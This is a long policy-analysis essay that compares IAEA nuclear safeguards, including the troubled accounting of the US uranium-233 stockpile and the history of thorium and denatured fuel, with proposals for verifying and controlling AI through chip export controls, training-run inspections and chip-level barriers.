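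A civilian nuclear plant is separate from most of the economy, so its inspectors learn little about anything else. For safeguards, this difference from AI is a more serious objection to the comparison than the number of things AI can do. Daley proposes monitoring that reveals whether a party complied and as little else as possible. He says it is conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state.

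### The nuclear regime as an export cartel

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about inputs concerns excludability, the extent to which a supplier can keep others from getting something. A nuclear chain reaction requires special materials that few can obtain. They therefore describe the nuclear regime, of which the IAEA is a central part, as "essentially an export cartel". Its members supply nuclear materials to countries that want energy and deny them to countries that want weapons. A cartel works only while outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn see nothing in AI that meets this condition.

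Chips come closest to nuclear material. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge the concentration that Belfield relies on, with TSMC dominating production, ASML supplying its machines and Nvidia dominating design. But they think it is temporary, partly because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. Smuggling and more efficient algorithms weaken the controls further. On this view, export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and governments should ask how to use that time.

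Critics of the nuclear comparison also question who would need the restricted chips. If freely available models are only slightly worse than the best ones and good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, states would have much less reason to stockpile chips. Controlling the few leading companies would then not control the uses that matter.

Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with nuclear technology, which they say depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". This poorly describes what makes bombs hard to build. Thorium, for example, is common, but it can't be used in a bomb without a reactor and a plant to process the fuel. The scarce things are industrial plants and their products, and advanced chips are scarce in much the same way.

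Klyman and Piliero see one important likeness between nuclear weapons and AI. Making a bomb requires enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and building a large AI model similarly requires advanced chips. They think compute can be controlled and that restrictions could limit who builds the most advanced models. The critics therefore disagree about the part of the comparison that matters most to people who want to inspect data centres.

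Klyman and Piliero are much more pessimistic about what happens after training. They think almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly, and new users can cheaply remove its safety restrictions with a little more training. Private companies also dominate the field. In 2023, they built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, so governments lack the monopoly on chips, talent and know-how that they would need to enforce harsh restrictions.

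The word "cartel" also leaves out much of nuclear history. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Robichaud attributes this partly to export controls and safeguards. He also credits American and Soviet protection of allies, the threat of sanctions and military force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb, which he thinks may have mattered most. In his account, most countries, including some that could have built nuclear weapons, weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them.

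If Robichaud is right, non-proliferation can succeed without complete control of an input, and the cartel argument is much weaker. His account is less helpful to anyone designing inspections for AI, because alliances and norms are not inspection methods. The nuclear norm is also closely tied to a taboo that grew out of the suffering in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Nuclear accounting does not depend on exports either. If a state under full safeguards bred uranium-233 from its own thorium, inspectors would check the balance as they would for imported material. An export cartel's role is to give states a reason to accept inspectors, and chip exports have the same role in Belfield's plan.

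### Value by degrees

Acquiring a first nuclear weapon, even an old and crude one, changes how other states treat a country. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and US strikes on Iran's Natanz and Fordow sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much that threshold matters. Most military technologies, such as machine guns and aircraft carriers, have no comparable threshold and become more useful as they improve. Horowitz and Kahn put AI in this group.

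In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's significant quantity is tied to a sudden increase in danger, the first bomb. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, any limit on training compute is somewhat arbitrary. But a small violation would then bring only a small advantage, so inspectors could tolerate missing more of them.

Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, which is that a breakthrough in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting lead, though in 2025 they considered the concept "ambiguous and unproven". The exception is bigger than they make it sound, because the IAEA-like body that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 was specifically for superintelligence.

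An AI breakthrough as decisive as the first bomb would also make it harder to agree on inspections. Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting monopoly has no incentive to let rivals monitor its progress. Monitoring is easier to negotiate when neither side is sure that a lead will last.

### What the critics would use instead

Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on existing institutions, since regulators already oversee bank loans, consumer products and weapons testing, and will have to deal with AI in all these areas. They suggest using the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Telecommunication Union and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea as models. All four manage the safe and coordinated use of things that many states and individuals already have.

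Klyman and Piliero look to agreements that restrict behaviour. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let both navies keep their ships but restricted how they operated near each other and required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest that an AI version could require notice of dangerous incidents or large training runs. They also favour the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

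LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time society has to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widespread.

These alternatives are well suited to AI already in wide use, but less suited to a government that secretly trains a forbidden model. Countries follow aviation rules largely so that their aircraft can land abroad, and a state gains nothing similar by declaring a secret project. Belfield compares his agency with a proposed international body, modeled partly on ICAO, that would certify each country's regulation of AI. His agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, although he regards the difference as a matter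 of degree. The notice of training runs that Klyman and Piliero propose is itself close to a safeguards declaration, and someone would still have to verify it.

### Whether the comparison needs a close likeness

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, thinks the critics overlook many of the comparison's uses. She searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history to recommend AI policies, and reviewed 43 of the works she found. She found that researchers often use the comparison for purposes that do not require AI to be much like nuclear technology.

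One purpose of the nuclear comparison is to borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues based their plan for deterrence by sabotage on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. Stafford and colleagues combined theories of arms races and patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

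Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy, and Ord, another researcher in the review, concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Hatz also considers it a useful lesson to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. By that standard, Horowitz and Kahn's essay uses the comparison well.

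Nuclear history can make drastic proposals easier to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of atomic energy, and although the formal plan of 1946 failed, researchers now cite such efforts when they propose international control of AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* contains a more modest proposal called NPT+, which combines non-proliferation with norms on how states use AI. But the paper also includes the caveat that non-proliferation may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons.

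Hatz's reply succeeds for these looser uses, but it does not justify transferring safeguards designs. She says that direct transfer would require a closer similarity, and she accepts the common criticism that copying the whole IAEA would be inappropriate. Deterrence theory can apply to any two rivals able to hurt each other, but a material balance works only because nuclear material does not appear or vanish without a physical cause. If a kilogram is missing, either the records or measurements are wrong or the material is somewhere else. A designer who wants to use this method for AI has to find something that is conserved in the same way.

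Her review also cannot show that the comparison does more good than harm. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and works that made no explicit recommendations for AI. The 43 that remained probably overrepresent researchers who had already found the comparison useful.

Some of the works Hatz reviewed, including Baker's study, do try to transfer something more concrete. In another, Sastry and colleagues adapt the logic of controlling a physical input, but warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Both arguments depend on facts about chips, which Hatz's defence of looser comparisons cannot supply.

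### The facts in dispute

Horowitz and Kahn expect the chip industry to become less concentrated as Chinese companies catch up. Belfield expects it to stay concentrated for the foreseeable future, because the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build and several near-monopolies have kept high profits despite attempts to compete with them.

They also disagree about which models are dangerous. If a cheaper model slightly behind the best is enough for a serious attack, Belfield's focus on the largest training runs will miss much of the danger. The answer may differ between, say, a cyberattack by criminals and a state's attempt to gain a decisive lead. Whether AI could provide such a lead is also disputed, since nobody has established whether it has a threshold as consequential as the first bomb.

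Engineers can start testing now whether inspectors could verify a training run without learning too much else. Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists try out candidate systems in short cycles, measuring what each can detect and what it leaks, before governments fix their negotiating positions.

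## How well uranium-233 has been safeguarded in practice

Thorium breeding would be a more useful precedent for AI if inspectors had already tracked large amounts of uranium-233 and shown that their methods worked. The largest published record, from the United States, is not encouraging. The country separated more than 1.5 tonnes of uranium-233 from used thorium fuel between 1954 and 1970.

### The American balance

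The United States first made uranium-233 in small amounts for weapons research. In the 1960s it made much more, because the Atomic Energy Commission expected uranium to run short and wanted fuel for breeder reactors. *Managing the Uranium-233 Stockpile of the United States* (Alvarez, 2013) uses published figures to check whether the quantities are consistent. Alvarez wrote it for the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, and had earlier helped oversee a government review of how the material was stored.

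Alvarez counts 1,556 kg of uranium-233 separated at four plants. About 655 kg of it fuelled research reactors or ended up in waste, and sites belonging to the Department of Energy, the commission's successor, held about 805 kg in 1999. That leaves a remainder:

**1,556 kg separated − 655 kg used or lost to waste − 805 kg in store = 96 kg**

The remainder, 96 kg, is about 6% of the amount separated. Alvarez compares this with the department's official inventory difference of 2.1% for plutonium. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of uranium-233 as 8 kg, so 96 kg is twelve significant quantities. However, the paper's conclusion gives a different total, 123 kg, without deriving it.

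The comparison with plutonium is rough. The plutonium figure comes from the department's own accounts, while the uranium-233 figure is an outsider's subtraction of rounded estimates from several reports. It has no error estimate, so nobody can compare the difference with the measurement uncertainty, as an accountant normally would. The least certain entry is probably the 655 kg, which combines reactor fuel and waste. If the true figure were 15% higher, the gap would disappear, and the IAEA expects an error of 25% when an operator closes the balance at a waste store. Percentages also obscure the absolute amounts. Alvarez puts American plutonium production at about 100 tonnes, and 2.1% of that is about two tonnes.

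The amount of material in storage is also uncertain. Published estimates range from 359 to 450 kg for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the main storage site, and from 352 to 411 kg for Idaho National Laboratory. Together the two ranges span 150 kg, which is more than the gap itself. Some of the spread at Oak Ridge may reflect deliveries, since other sites sent their material there. Deliveries are a less convincing explanation for Idaho, where the two estimates come from reports written a year apart. Alvarez also gives a third Idaho figure, 323 kg, for the stock that the laboratory began shipping to Nevada in 2010 for burial.

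Part of the reason for the confusion is that staff had not always checked their records against a physical count. In 1996, the department's Inspector General, its internal auditor, reported that managers at Oak Ridge, Idaho and the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado had not carried out all the required physical inventories, and that one site had not taken measurements. The managers blamed safety concerns and interruptions to operations. The audit covered weapons-usable material in general, not only uranium-233, and the Inspector General warned that longer delays made it more likely that someone could move material unnoticed.

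A separate review later that year found uranium-233 in containers stored outdoors, in drums buried under mounds of earth, and in packages that nobody had inspected for decades. Safety concerns are hard to avoid because the radiation that thorium's advocates say protects uranium-233 from theft also makes it unpleasant to handle and measure.

Alvarez does not allege theft and allows for several innocent explanations. More uranium-233 may have gone into waste than officials have reported, or may still exist in diluted form. The amount at Los Alamos in 1997 and the amount used in weapons tests were still classified when he wrote, so he could not include them in his calculation. The department also says that measurement was less accurate before 1970, when its plants produced the material. Any of these could plausibly account for 96 kg. But decades later, nobody could tell from the published figures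 whether anything was missing. An AI regulator that began counting chips after companies had installed most of them would have similar trouble establishing its starting inventory.

The Department of Energy and its predecessor kept the accounts, and the department's own auditor, not the IAEA, checked them. Alvarez describes the department as regulating itself. The last separation campaign on his list ended in 1970, the year the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. An outside safety board recommended in 1997 that the department fix its uranium-233 storage, but the board had no power to set deadlines or impose fines, and the matter took eleven years to close. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how well international inspectors would do, though it is better evidence about what can happen when the owner of a dangerous material also keeps its accounts.

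Rod Adams, a nuclear advocate and former submarine engineer officer, had replied to Alvarez's report before the journal printed it. In *Uranium 233 is a valuable resource, no matter what Robert Alvarez believes*, Adams (2012) objects to treating the stock as a hazard at all. He calls it "carefully protected", says it holds as much energy as 23 million barrels of oil, and wants it used to start a fleet of thorium breeder reactors. He also thinks uranium-233 would be harder to steal from a working reactor than from almost anywhere else.

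Adams argues for using the material but does not address the 96 kg or the missed inventories. He also puts the stock at about 3,400 pounds, which is close to the total ever separated and nearly twice the amount in storage in 1999. If his energy estimate rests on that figure, it is nearly double what it should be. The error suggests how easily people confuse the amount a country has produced with the amount it still has.

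### Getting rid of the stockpile

In 2005, Congress gave the uranium-233 at Oak Ridge to the Department of Energy's clean-up office for disposal. As of 2012, disposal was due to finish in 2018. According to the department's *Oak Ridge Hits Midpoint in Uranium-233 Processing Campaign* (2026), the contractor had disposed of 75% of the inventory by March 2026. Half of the inventory was already solid and needed no processing, and the contractor finished disposing of it in 2017. The other half has to be diluted and converted into a form safe to transport, and the contractor is about halfway through that work.

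The easier half of the material was more controversial. Much of it came from Indian Point, a commercial reactor near New York that had briefly used thorium. The Indian Point material contained 101 kg of uranium-233 mixed with 796 kg of uranium-235. The department planned to bury it in shallow trenches in Nevada, which meant ending safeguards on it. Alvarez objected that this would set a bad precedent. In 1998, the department had ended safeguards on some plutonium waste on condition that the plutonium was diluted to below 10%, whereas about 86% of the uranium from Indian Point was fissile.

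The remaining material is harder to handle. Workers began with the less radioactive canisters in 2019, using sealed boxes with built-in gloves. In 2022 they moved on to the more radioactive ones, which they open by remote control behind shielding. The Department of Energy's *Uranium-233 Disposition Project* (2024) dated this phase 2022 to 2028. Workers began cutting up the largest canisters in late June 2026, according to the department's *Creative Fix Moves Priority Project at ORNL Forward, Saving $175 Million* (2026). Its latest announcement, *Oak Ridge's New Lab Speeds Cleanup and Cancer Research* (2026), says only that "challenging work remains" in the coming years.

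These announcements report progress as percentages of the inventory and pounds of finished waste, which reached nearly 650,000 by March. They do not give a reconciled total in kilograms of uranium-233, so they do not change Alvarez's balance. Opening and processing the remaining canisters is probably the last good chance to measure what is in them.

Thorium advocates still want the disposal stopped. Before processing each batch, the contractor extracts thorium-229, a rare isotope used to make experimental cancer treatments. Energy from Thorium's *The Hidden Tragedy Inside the Medical Miracle at Oak Ridge* (2026) welcomes the medical work but regrets the loss of the uranium. Two US senators have introduced a bill to preserve the stock. *Tuberville, Marshall Introduce Bill to Save Clean, Safe Nuclear Power*, from Senator Tuberville's office, presents the bill as a way to avoid relying on Russian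 reactor fuel.

### Instruments made for other materials

Newer work on uranium-233 is mostly about plants that do not exist yet. Worrall and colleagues (2016), in *Safeguards Considerations for Thorium Fuel Cycles*, expected countries to be deploying thorium fuel by around 2025 and warned that they might later export the technology. They called developing safeguards for it "a matter of some urgency" and found that the problems remained "largely uninvestigated" because the safeguards community was still concentrating on uranium-235 and plutonium. Deployment has been slower than they expected, which has given inspectors some extra time. In November 2025, China had only just begun converting thorium in a two-megawatt test reactor.

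Five years later, little had changed. In *Safeguards Technology Considerations and Research Needs for Thorium Fuel Cycles*, an Oak Ridge briefing to a National Academies committee, Evans-Worrall (2021) said that existing detectors and methods were designed for uranium-235 and plutonium. The difficulty is physical. Inspectors prefer to measure material without opening its container. They can do this by recording the radiation the material gives off or by firing neutrons into it and recording the response.

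Uranium-233 emits only weak gamma rays, which those from its contaminant, uranium-232, soon mask. It also emits too few neutrons of its own to be useful for measurement. Firing neutrons at it produces a signal, but uranium-235 responds in much the same way. *Distinguishing fissile uranium isotopes using an active well neutron coincidence counter*, a study from Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, describes this problem with standard equipment. An instrument may therefore detect fissile uranium without determining how much of each isotope is present. This matters for accounting because the two isotopes have different significant quantities.

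Uranium-233 in thorium fuel is normally mixed with other fissile material, because thorium is not fissile and needs such material to start a chain reaction. The Indian Point uranium, with almost eight times as much uranium-235 as uranium-233, is an extreme example. Laboratories can distinguish the isotopes in a sample, but inspectors cannot send them a sample from every container.

Evans-Worrall found no ready-made way to measure the mass of uranium-233 without taking samples, and reported that safeguards technology was less mature than the reactors it was meant to monitor. Her team recommended drawing up provisional accuracy targets for thorium measurements, like those the IAEA already has for conventional materials. But she cautioned that a fuel cycle that is difficult to safeguard is not necessarily more vulnerable to proliferation.

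American researchers had anticipated the difficulty much earlier. At Los Alamos, Hakkila, Barnes and colleagues (1978), in *Preliminary Concepts*, designed a safeguards system, only on paper, for a plant that would recover uranium and thorium from used fuel. Nobody had demonstrated such a plant, so they extrapolated from experience with plutonium plants. They acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that accurate measurement was possible in such strong radiation under realistic conditions, and they planned to follow up with computer simulations.

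There is no sign that anyone built the plant or its safeguards system. According to Alvarez, the United States had effectively abandoned thorium for plutonium-fuelled reactors by 1977, the year before the Los Alamos report came out. The design is useful as an early list of problems, but it has no operating record for AI regulators to learn from.

### Fuel that inspectors cannot count

Ordinary reactors are among the easier places to inspect. According to *Molten Salt Reactor Safeguards* (McComb, 2025), a presentation by an IAEA official, inspectors count and identify the fresh fuel assemblies, put the reactor under surveillance, count the assemblies again when the core is open, and verify the used fuel after it comes out.

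Solid thorium fuel fits this routine reasonably well, although counting the assemblies does not show how much uranium-233 has formed inside them. The Shippingport reactor, for example, stopped running in 1982, but according to Adams, the laboratory work that proved it had bred more fuel than it used took another five years. Until then, the amount of new uranium-233 was known only from calculation.

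Inspectors cannot count fuel assemblies in a molten-salt reactor because its fuel is a liquid that circulates through the core, pipes and heat exchangers. The fuel's composition changes constantly, and some designs add or remove material while the reactor is running. *Safeguards Challenges for Molten Salt Reactors* (Kovacic, Worrall and colleagues) explains that such a plant can combine a reactor with fuel processing, two activities that inspectors normally handle separately and with different methods. The paper concluded that the IAEA did not have "the policies, concepts, approaches, or technologies" it needed for these reactors.

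Kovacic and colleagues think the methods used at fuel-processing plants, which also handle liquids, would need careful evaluation and probably changes before being used at molten-salt reactors. Processing plants shut down for cleaning and stocktaking, whereas reactor salt stays above 400°C, corrodes instruments and is intensely radioactive. Some material may also stick to the pipes or solidify. The annual inventory would be very difficult, so they suggest that the IAEA might have to monitor the process continuously instead. They note, as a mitigating factor, that the salt in some designs contains so little fissile material that a significant quantity would take up a large volume.

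Much of this comes from the molten-salt design rather than from thorium. A molten-salt reactor running on ordinary uranium would also have no fuel assemblies to count, while a conventional reactor with solid thorium fuel would have them. But China has chosen to combine molten salt with thorium, and India has a design that does the same, so inspectors there would face an unfamiliar form of fuel and an unfamiliar isotope together. The IAEA's accounting rules cover uranium-233 but not protactinium-233, the short-lived isotope that decays into it.

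Most of these warnings come from a small group of researchers at Oak Ridge, whose laboratory would benefit from more research on the subject. Other bodies agree with them, though. A committee of the US National Academies found in *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023) that safeguards tailored to uranium and plutonium "are not applicable" to thorium systems, and that thorium systems need their own safeguards technology because they come in so many variants. McComb's presentation on behalf of the IAEA lists many of the same difficulties with liquid fuel.

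### Progress since 2021

Measurement has improved the most. The University of Michigan's *Neutron signatures can help safeguard thorium reactors* (2024) reports techniques that identify uranium-233 and estimate its quantity without damaging the sample. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *New NDA Methods for Thorium Fuel Cycle Safeguards* (2025) describes a portable method for measuring uranium-233 and uranium-235 in a mixture. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so the instrument can measure both by detecting which neutrons do not pass through the sample. With suitable detectors, the method works despite strong gamma radiation.

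Another study from the same laboratory, *A safeguards approach for molten salt reactors* (2025), measured uranium-233 directly in samples of freshly irradiated fuel salt. Each measurement took about 13 minutes, which is short compared with the IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of separated uranium-233 within a month. But the researchers used a high-sensitivity laboratory system, the activity they report corresponds to only about four milligrams of uranium-233, and the salt had undergone far less fission than fuel in a working reactor would. It is not yet known whether the method would work on such fuel or for a whole plant.

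Designers have also begun to consider inspection before they build, an approach the IAEA calls "safeguards by design". Reed, Evans and Kovacic (2022), in *Safeguards for the Lithium Fluoride Thorium Reactor*, assessed how an operator could keep accounts for a reactor that Flibe Energy, an American company, was designing. They recommended changes to make the accounting easier, and the company revised its design. The reactor has not been built, so no inspector has tested the revised accounts. The IAEA is holding similar discussions with other reactor companies, and McComb says it is developing model approaches it could apply to more than one plant. Baker's plan for AI chips follows the same logic, since a monitoring mechanism is much easier to include in a new chip than to add to one already in use.

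Progress on the accounting system as a whole has been slower. At a meeting of the American Nuclear Society (2026) in August, five years after the Oak Ridge briefing, three Oak Ridge researchers were still proposing a method for developing an accounting approach for liquid-fuelled reactors. Jovanovic, in *Neutron Signatures for Nondestructive Assay in Thorium Fuel Cycles*, likewise wrote that best practice for safeguarding thorium reactors was "not yet established", although he expected several to start up by 2030.

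According to Evans-Worrall, the IAEA's report on its 2018 safeguards symposium named verification of thorium fuel as a challenge. The symposium is held every four years, and the latest opened in Vienna on 9 November 2026. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) listed small and mobile reactors, nuclear propulsion and fusion among its themes, but not thorium. In *Viewpoint*, an article by IAEA staff, Madden announced a training day on applying safeguards to new reactor designs.

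At the opening of the IAEA's safeguards symposium, Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, cited closer work with industry on reactor design and continued development of inspectors' equipment. Xinhua's report on his remarks, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), did not mention thorium either. Individual speakers may well have discussed it, but the symposium would have been a natural place to announce a finished method for safeguarding thorium plants, and neither its themes nor the news report suggests that the agency has one.

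### Which thorium plants inspectors can visit

Neither India, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nor China, which is a nuclear-weapon state, has to open its whole thorium programme to the IAEA. Each has an agreement with the agency that covers only selected sites.

Inspectors may still visit some thorium plants in India and China. Whether they visit the molten-salt reactor in Gansu or a particular Indian plant depends on which facilities the two agreements cover, which the general rules do not specify. It is therefore unsafe to assume that either programme gives the IAEA regular practice with uranium-233.

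The agency could get that practice in the United States. The National Academies committee recommended that the country let the IAEA into its new types of reactor, especially those with which inspectors have no experience. Access would be voluntary because the United States is also a nuclear-weapon state, and it would mainly serve to test methods for use in other countries.

Safeguards on thorium fuel may face a compulsory test in Indonesia, where ThorCon has planned the first deployment of its molten-salt reactor. The reactor runs on a mixture of thorium and low-enriched uranium. Because Indonesia belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, the reactor would come under full safeguards, and the IAEA would need a working way to account for liquid thorium fuel by the time the reactor started up.

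## Whether barriers built into a material or a product can replace inspection

The gaps in measuring uranium-233 would matter less if the material were very hard to misuse. Thorium's advocates have long argued that it is, because bred uranium-233 contains a strongly radiating impurity and fuel makers can dilute it with ordinary uranium. Both are built-in barriers, which make misuse harder without an inspector present. Some proposals for AI rely on similar barriers in chips and models.

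### Radiation as protection

Advocates say that radiation from the impurity, uranium-232, would give dangerous doses to anyone who stole the fuel or tried to process it. *Does a Thorium-based Nuclear Fuel Cycle Offer a Proliferation-Resistant Future?*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, calls such claims "overblown" because the amount of uranium-232 can vary. It adds that ordinary fuel makers would probably want as little of it as possible, since it endangers the people who handle the fuel. A plant's managers may therefore have a reason to weaken the barrier even if nobody there wants a bomb.

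Kang and von Hippel (2001), in *U-232 and the proliferation-resistance of U-233 in spent fuel*, examined how much uranium-232 forms in several kinds of reactor and fuel. They found that the protection varied greatly, and concluded that for thorium fuel cycles it "depends very much upon how they are implemented". Worrall and Worrall (2015), in *Thorium-Based Fuel Cycles Explained for Safeguards Practitioners*, likewise treat as myths both the idea of a single thorium fuel cycle and its "so-called" proliferation resistance. To count radiation as protection at a plant, an inspector would first have to verify which fuel the plant used and how it ran the reactor.

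In an exchange of letters with Hargraves and Moir in *American Scientist*, Cameron Reed of Alma College suggested that engineers might strengthen the barrier by making molten-salt thorium reactors produce more uranium-232, even if the reactors then performed worse. Hargraves and Moir, who favour these reactors, pointed to a different protection. A commercial reactor would breed only just enough uranium to keep itself running, so diverting any would stop it and alert the authorities. This protection works more by revealing diversion than by preventing it, and it helps only if someone outside the plant is paying attention. Hargraves and Moir also expected the IAEA to require accounting, surveillance and intrusive inspections.

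Radiation also hinders inspectors, but as Evans-Worrall cautioned, fuel that is hard to safeguard is not necessarily easier to misuse. The radiation from a container of thorium fuel might make it almost impossible for a thief to handle and also prevent an inspector from measuring its contents.

Safeguards work partly by deterrence, so weak safeguards can still make misuse more tempting. A government that expects nobody to notice may be willing to tolerate a lot of radiation. *Safeguards Considerations for Thorium Fuel Cycles* warned that without adequate safeguards methods, secret misuse could go undetected, which would weaken the deterrent.

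### Diluted fuel and guarded centres

The other barrier is dilution, which nuclear engineers call denaturing. The fuel maker mixes uranium-233 with uranium-238, the main isotope in natural uranium, until the mixture is not directly usable in a bomb. Because both are uranium, ordinary chemical processing cannot separate them.

The idea is older than nuclear power stations. In March 1946 the US government published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which proposed putting all dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. It suggested that denaturing might widen the range of activities the authority could safely license to individual countries. Some of the public took this to mean that denatured material was harmless. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called together a dozen of its scientists, including Oppenheimer, Bethe and Seaborg, to correct the impression.

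The press release archived as the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) denied that controls "based solely on denaturing could provide adequate safety". A country would need large industrial plants to undo this dilution, and the release estimated that building them and producing a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. But it considered it unwise to count on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plants already existed. Dilution gave other countries time to react, but only some form of inspection could show how much.

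Interest in thorium revived in the 1970s because of plutonium. US regulators hoped to decide in 1977 whether power companies could extract plutonium from used fuel and recycle it. The decision would make little economic difference to consumers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1976). In the same magazine, Harold Feiveson and Theodore Taylor of Princeton proposed denatured thorium fuel as an alternative. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and redirected research money towards other fuel cycles.

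Several groups then studied how a system based on diluted fuel might work. In 1978, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Interim assessment of the denatured 233U fuel cycle* evaluated a network of scattered power reactors running on denatured or low-enriched uranium. Secure "energy centers" would support them by breeding uranium-233 in plutonium-fuelled reactors and reprocessing used fuel. Pigford, Yang and Maeda (1978) described a system in which countries would run their own reactors on diluted fuel, and an international centre would use a special reactor to consume any plutonium it recovered. Sege, Strauch and colleagues (1979) also confined plutonium-fuelled reactors to secure centres but let the outlying sites use natural, low-enriched or denatured uranium.

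Most countries in these schemes would hold only fresh fuel that they could not use directly in a bomb. The separated uranium-233 and plutonium would be kept in a few places, which makes inspection easier but makes guarding each place far more important. Diluting uranium-233 with uranium-238 makes it less dangerous, but the uranium-238 also breeds some plutonium in the reactor.

The IAEA's rules are more lenient on uranium with less than 20% uranium-235. Ashley and colleagues describe a proposal to give diluted uranium-233 similar concessions in the rules on protection against theft, but the agency's 2011 guidance kept the existing categories, which cover uranium-233 in any form.

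### Lovins, De Volpi and the "technical fix"

In February 1979, Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who wanted to do without nuclear power altogether, attacked the enthusiasm for thorium in *Thorium Cycles and Proliferation*. He argued that a pure thorium cycle would take many decades to establish and would in effect replace plutonium with another bomb material. He did not think diluted fuel would be an effective safeguard even against a terrorist group, and he concluded that thorium of any kind was "not a technical fix".

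In *Thorium Cycles and Proliferation*, Lovins conceded that thorium was probably easier to safeguard than recycled plutonium, but he ranked both below using uranium once and leaving the used fuel unprocessed. If he was right, the decision whether to extract bomb material matters more than which element a reactor breeds it from.

Alexander De Volpi, a reactor physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, objected that September in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *More on thorium cycles and nuclear proliferation* (1979) printed his objections with the replies. He thought Lovins had ignored the safeguards and guards already surrounding nuclear material, and he noted that no terrorist group had produced a nuclear weapon in three decades. He said Lovins had also left out other routes to a bomb, the value of timely warning, and the possibility that energy shortages would push countries towards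 nuclear weapons. The two men also disagreed about technical figures, and neither changed his position.

De Volpi called the claims for Feiveson and Taylor's proposal "manifestly unsound", so he was not defending thorium as a fix. Lovins replied that he himself had criticised only the misconception that denatured thorium solved the problem, and that Robert Williams, one of the idea's supporters, rejected it too. So hardly anyone in the exchange believed that the fuel's own properties were enough to prevent its misuse. Lovins judged the material mostly on its own, while De Volpi judged it together with the institutions around it. The three decades without a terrorist bomb that De Volpi cited are evidence about those institutions, but little evidence about thorium, which few countries had used.

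Much of the rest of the exchange was about credentials. De Volpi complained that none of the people promoting or attacking denatured thorium had experience in reactor physics. Williams and Frank von Hippel replied that outsiders are usually the ones willing to challenge prejudices that insiders share.

Congress's auditors had reached a similar view of the technology in May. GAO's *Nuclear Reactor Options To Reduce the Risk of Proliferation* (1979) judged thorium better than uranium in some respects but not "proliferation proof", and found no reactor technology that was. It also reviewed proposals to protect plutonium, including "spiking", or contaminating it with dangerous levels of radiation. GAO thought such measures would make diversion harder, but none had got beyond the experimental stage. It also pointed out that a government could build separate plants for weapons material instead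 of using its power stations, which better civilian fuel would not prevent.

### The verdict of the international evaluation

Carter had also proposed an international study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE). According to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, 66 countries took part, and eight working groups held 134 meetings before the study closed in February 1980. The participants had agreed at the outset that the study was technical and its results would not bind them.

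INFCE considered ten technical measures, including denaturing, spiking and physical barriers. *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memorandum for US nuclear regulators, reported that such measures do a great deal to prevent theft but much less to prevent proliferation. Safeguards were more important than these measures, and institutional arrangements, such as plants owned by several countries, also had more potential.

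The same barrier can be a serious obstacle to theft but only delay proliferation by a government. A thief has to deal with the material quickly and in secret, without an industrial plant. A government already has the material, can spend years on it, and may have the necessary plants or be able to build them.

The Commission of the European Communities' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) ranked institutional measures first, safeguards second and technical measures last. The Commission also said that America's attempt to rely on radically new fuel cycles was unlikely to produce the hoped-for results. It had a stake in the question because it wanted to keep plutonium recycling available to Europe. Hanrahan warned that some people were wrongly presenting INFCE's reports as American approval of reprocessing. But he and the Commission agreed that technical barriers do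 little to stop a determined state.

INFCE declined to say whether thorium or plutonium cycles carried the greater risk, because the answer depended on circumstances that would change. It also warned countries not to underestimate the difficulty of setting up multinational fuel centres, and said that sharing these plants might spread the sensitive technology they were meant to contain.

### Barriers in chips and models

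Some of the chip features that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 would aid inspection, while others are barriers. A chip that estimates and reports its location gives an inspector evidence. A chip that shuts down in the wrong country, or stops when its supplier does not renew its authorisation, is a barrier in the same sense as diluted fuel.

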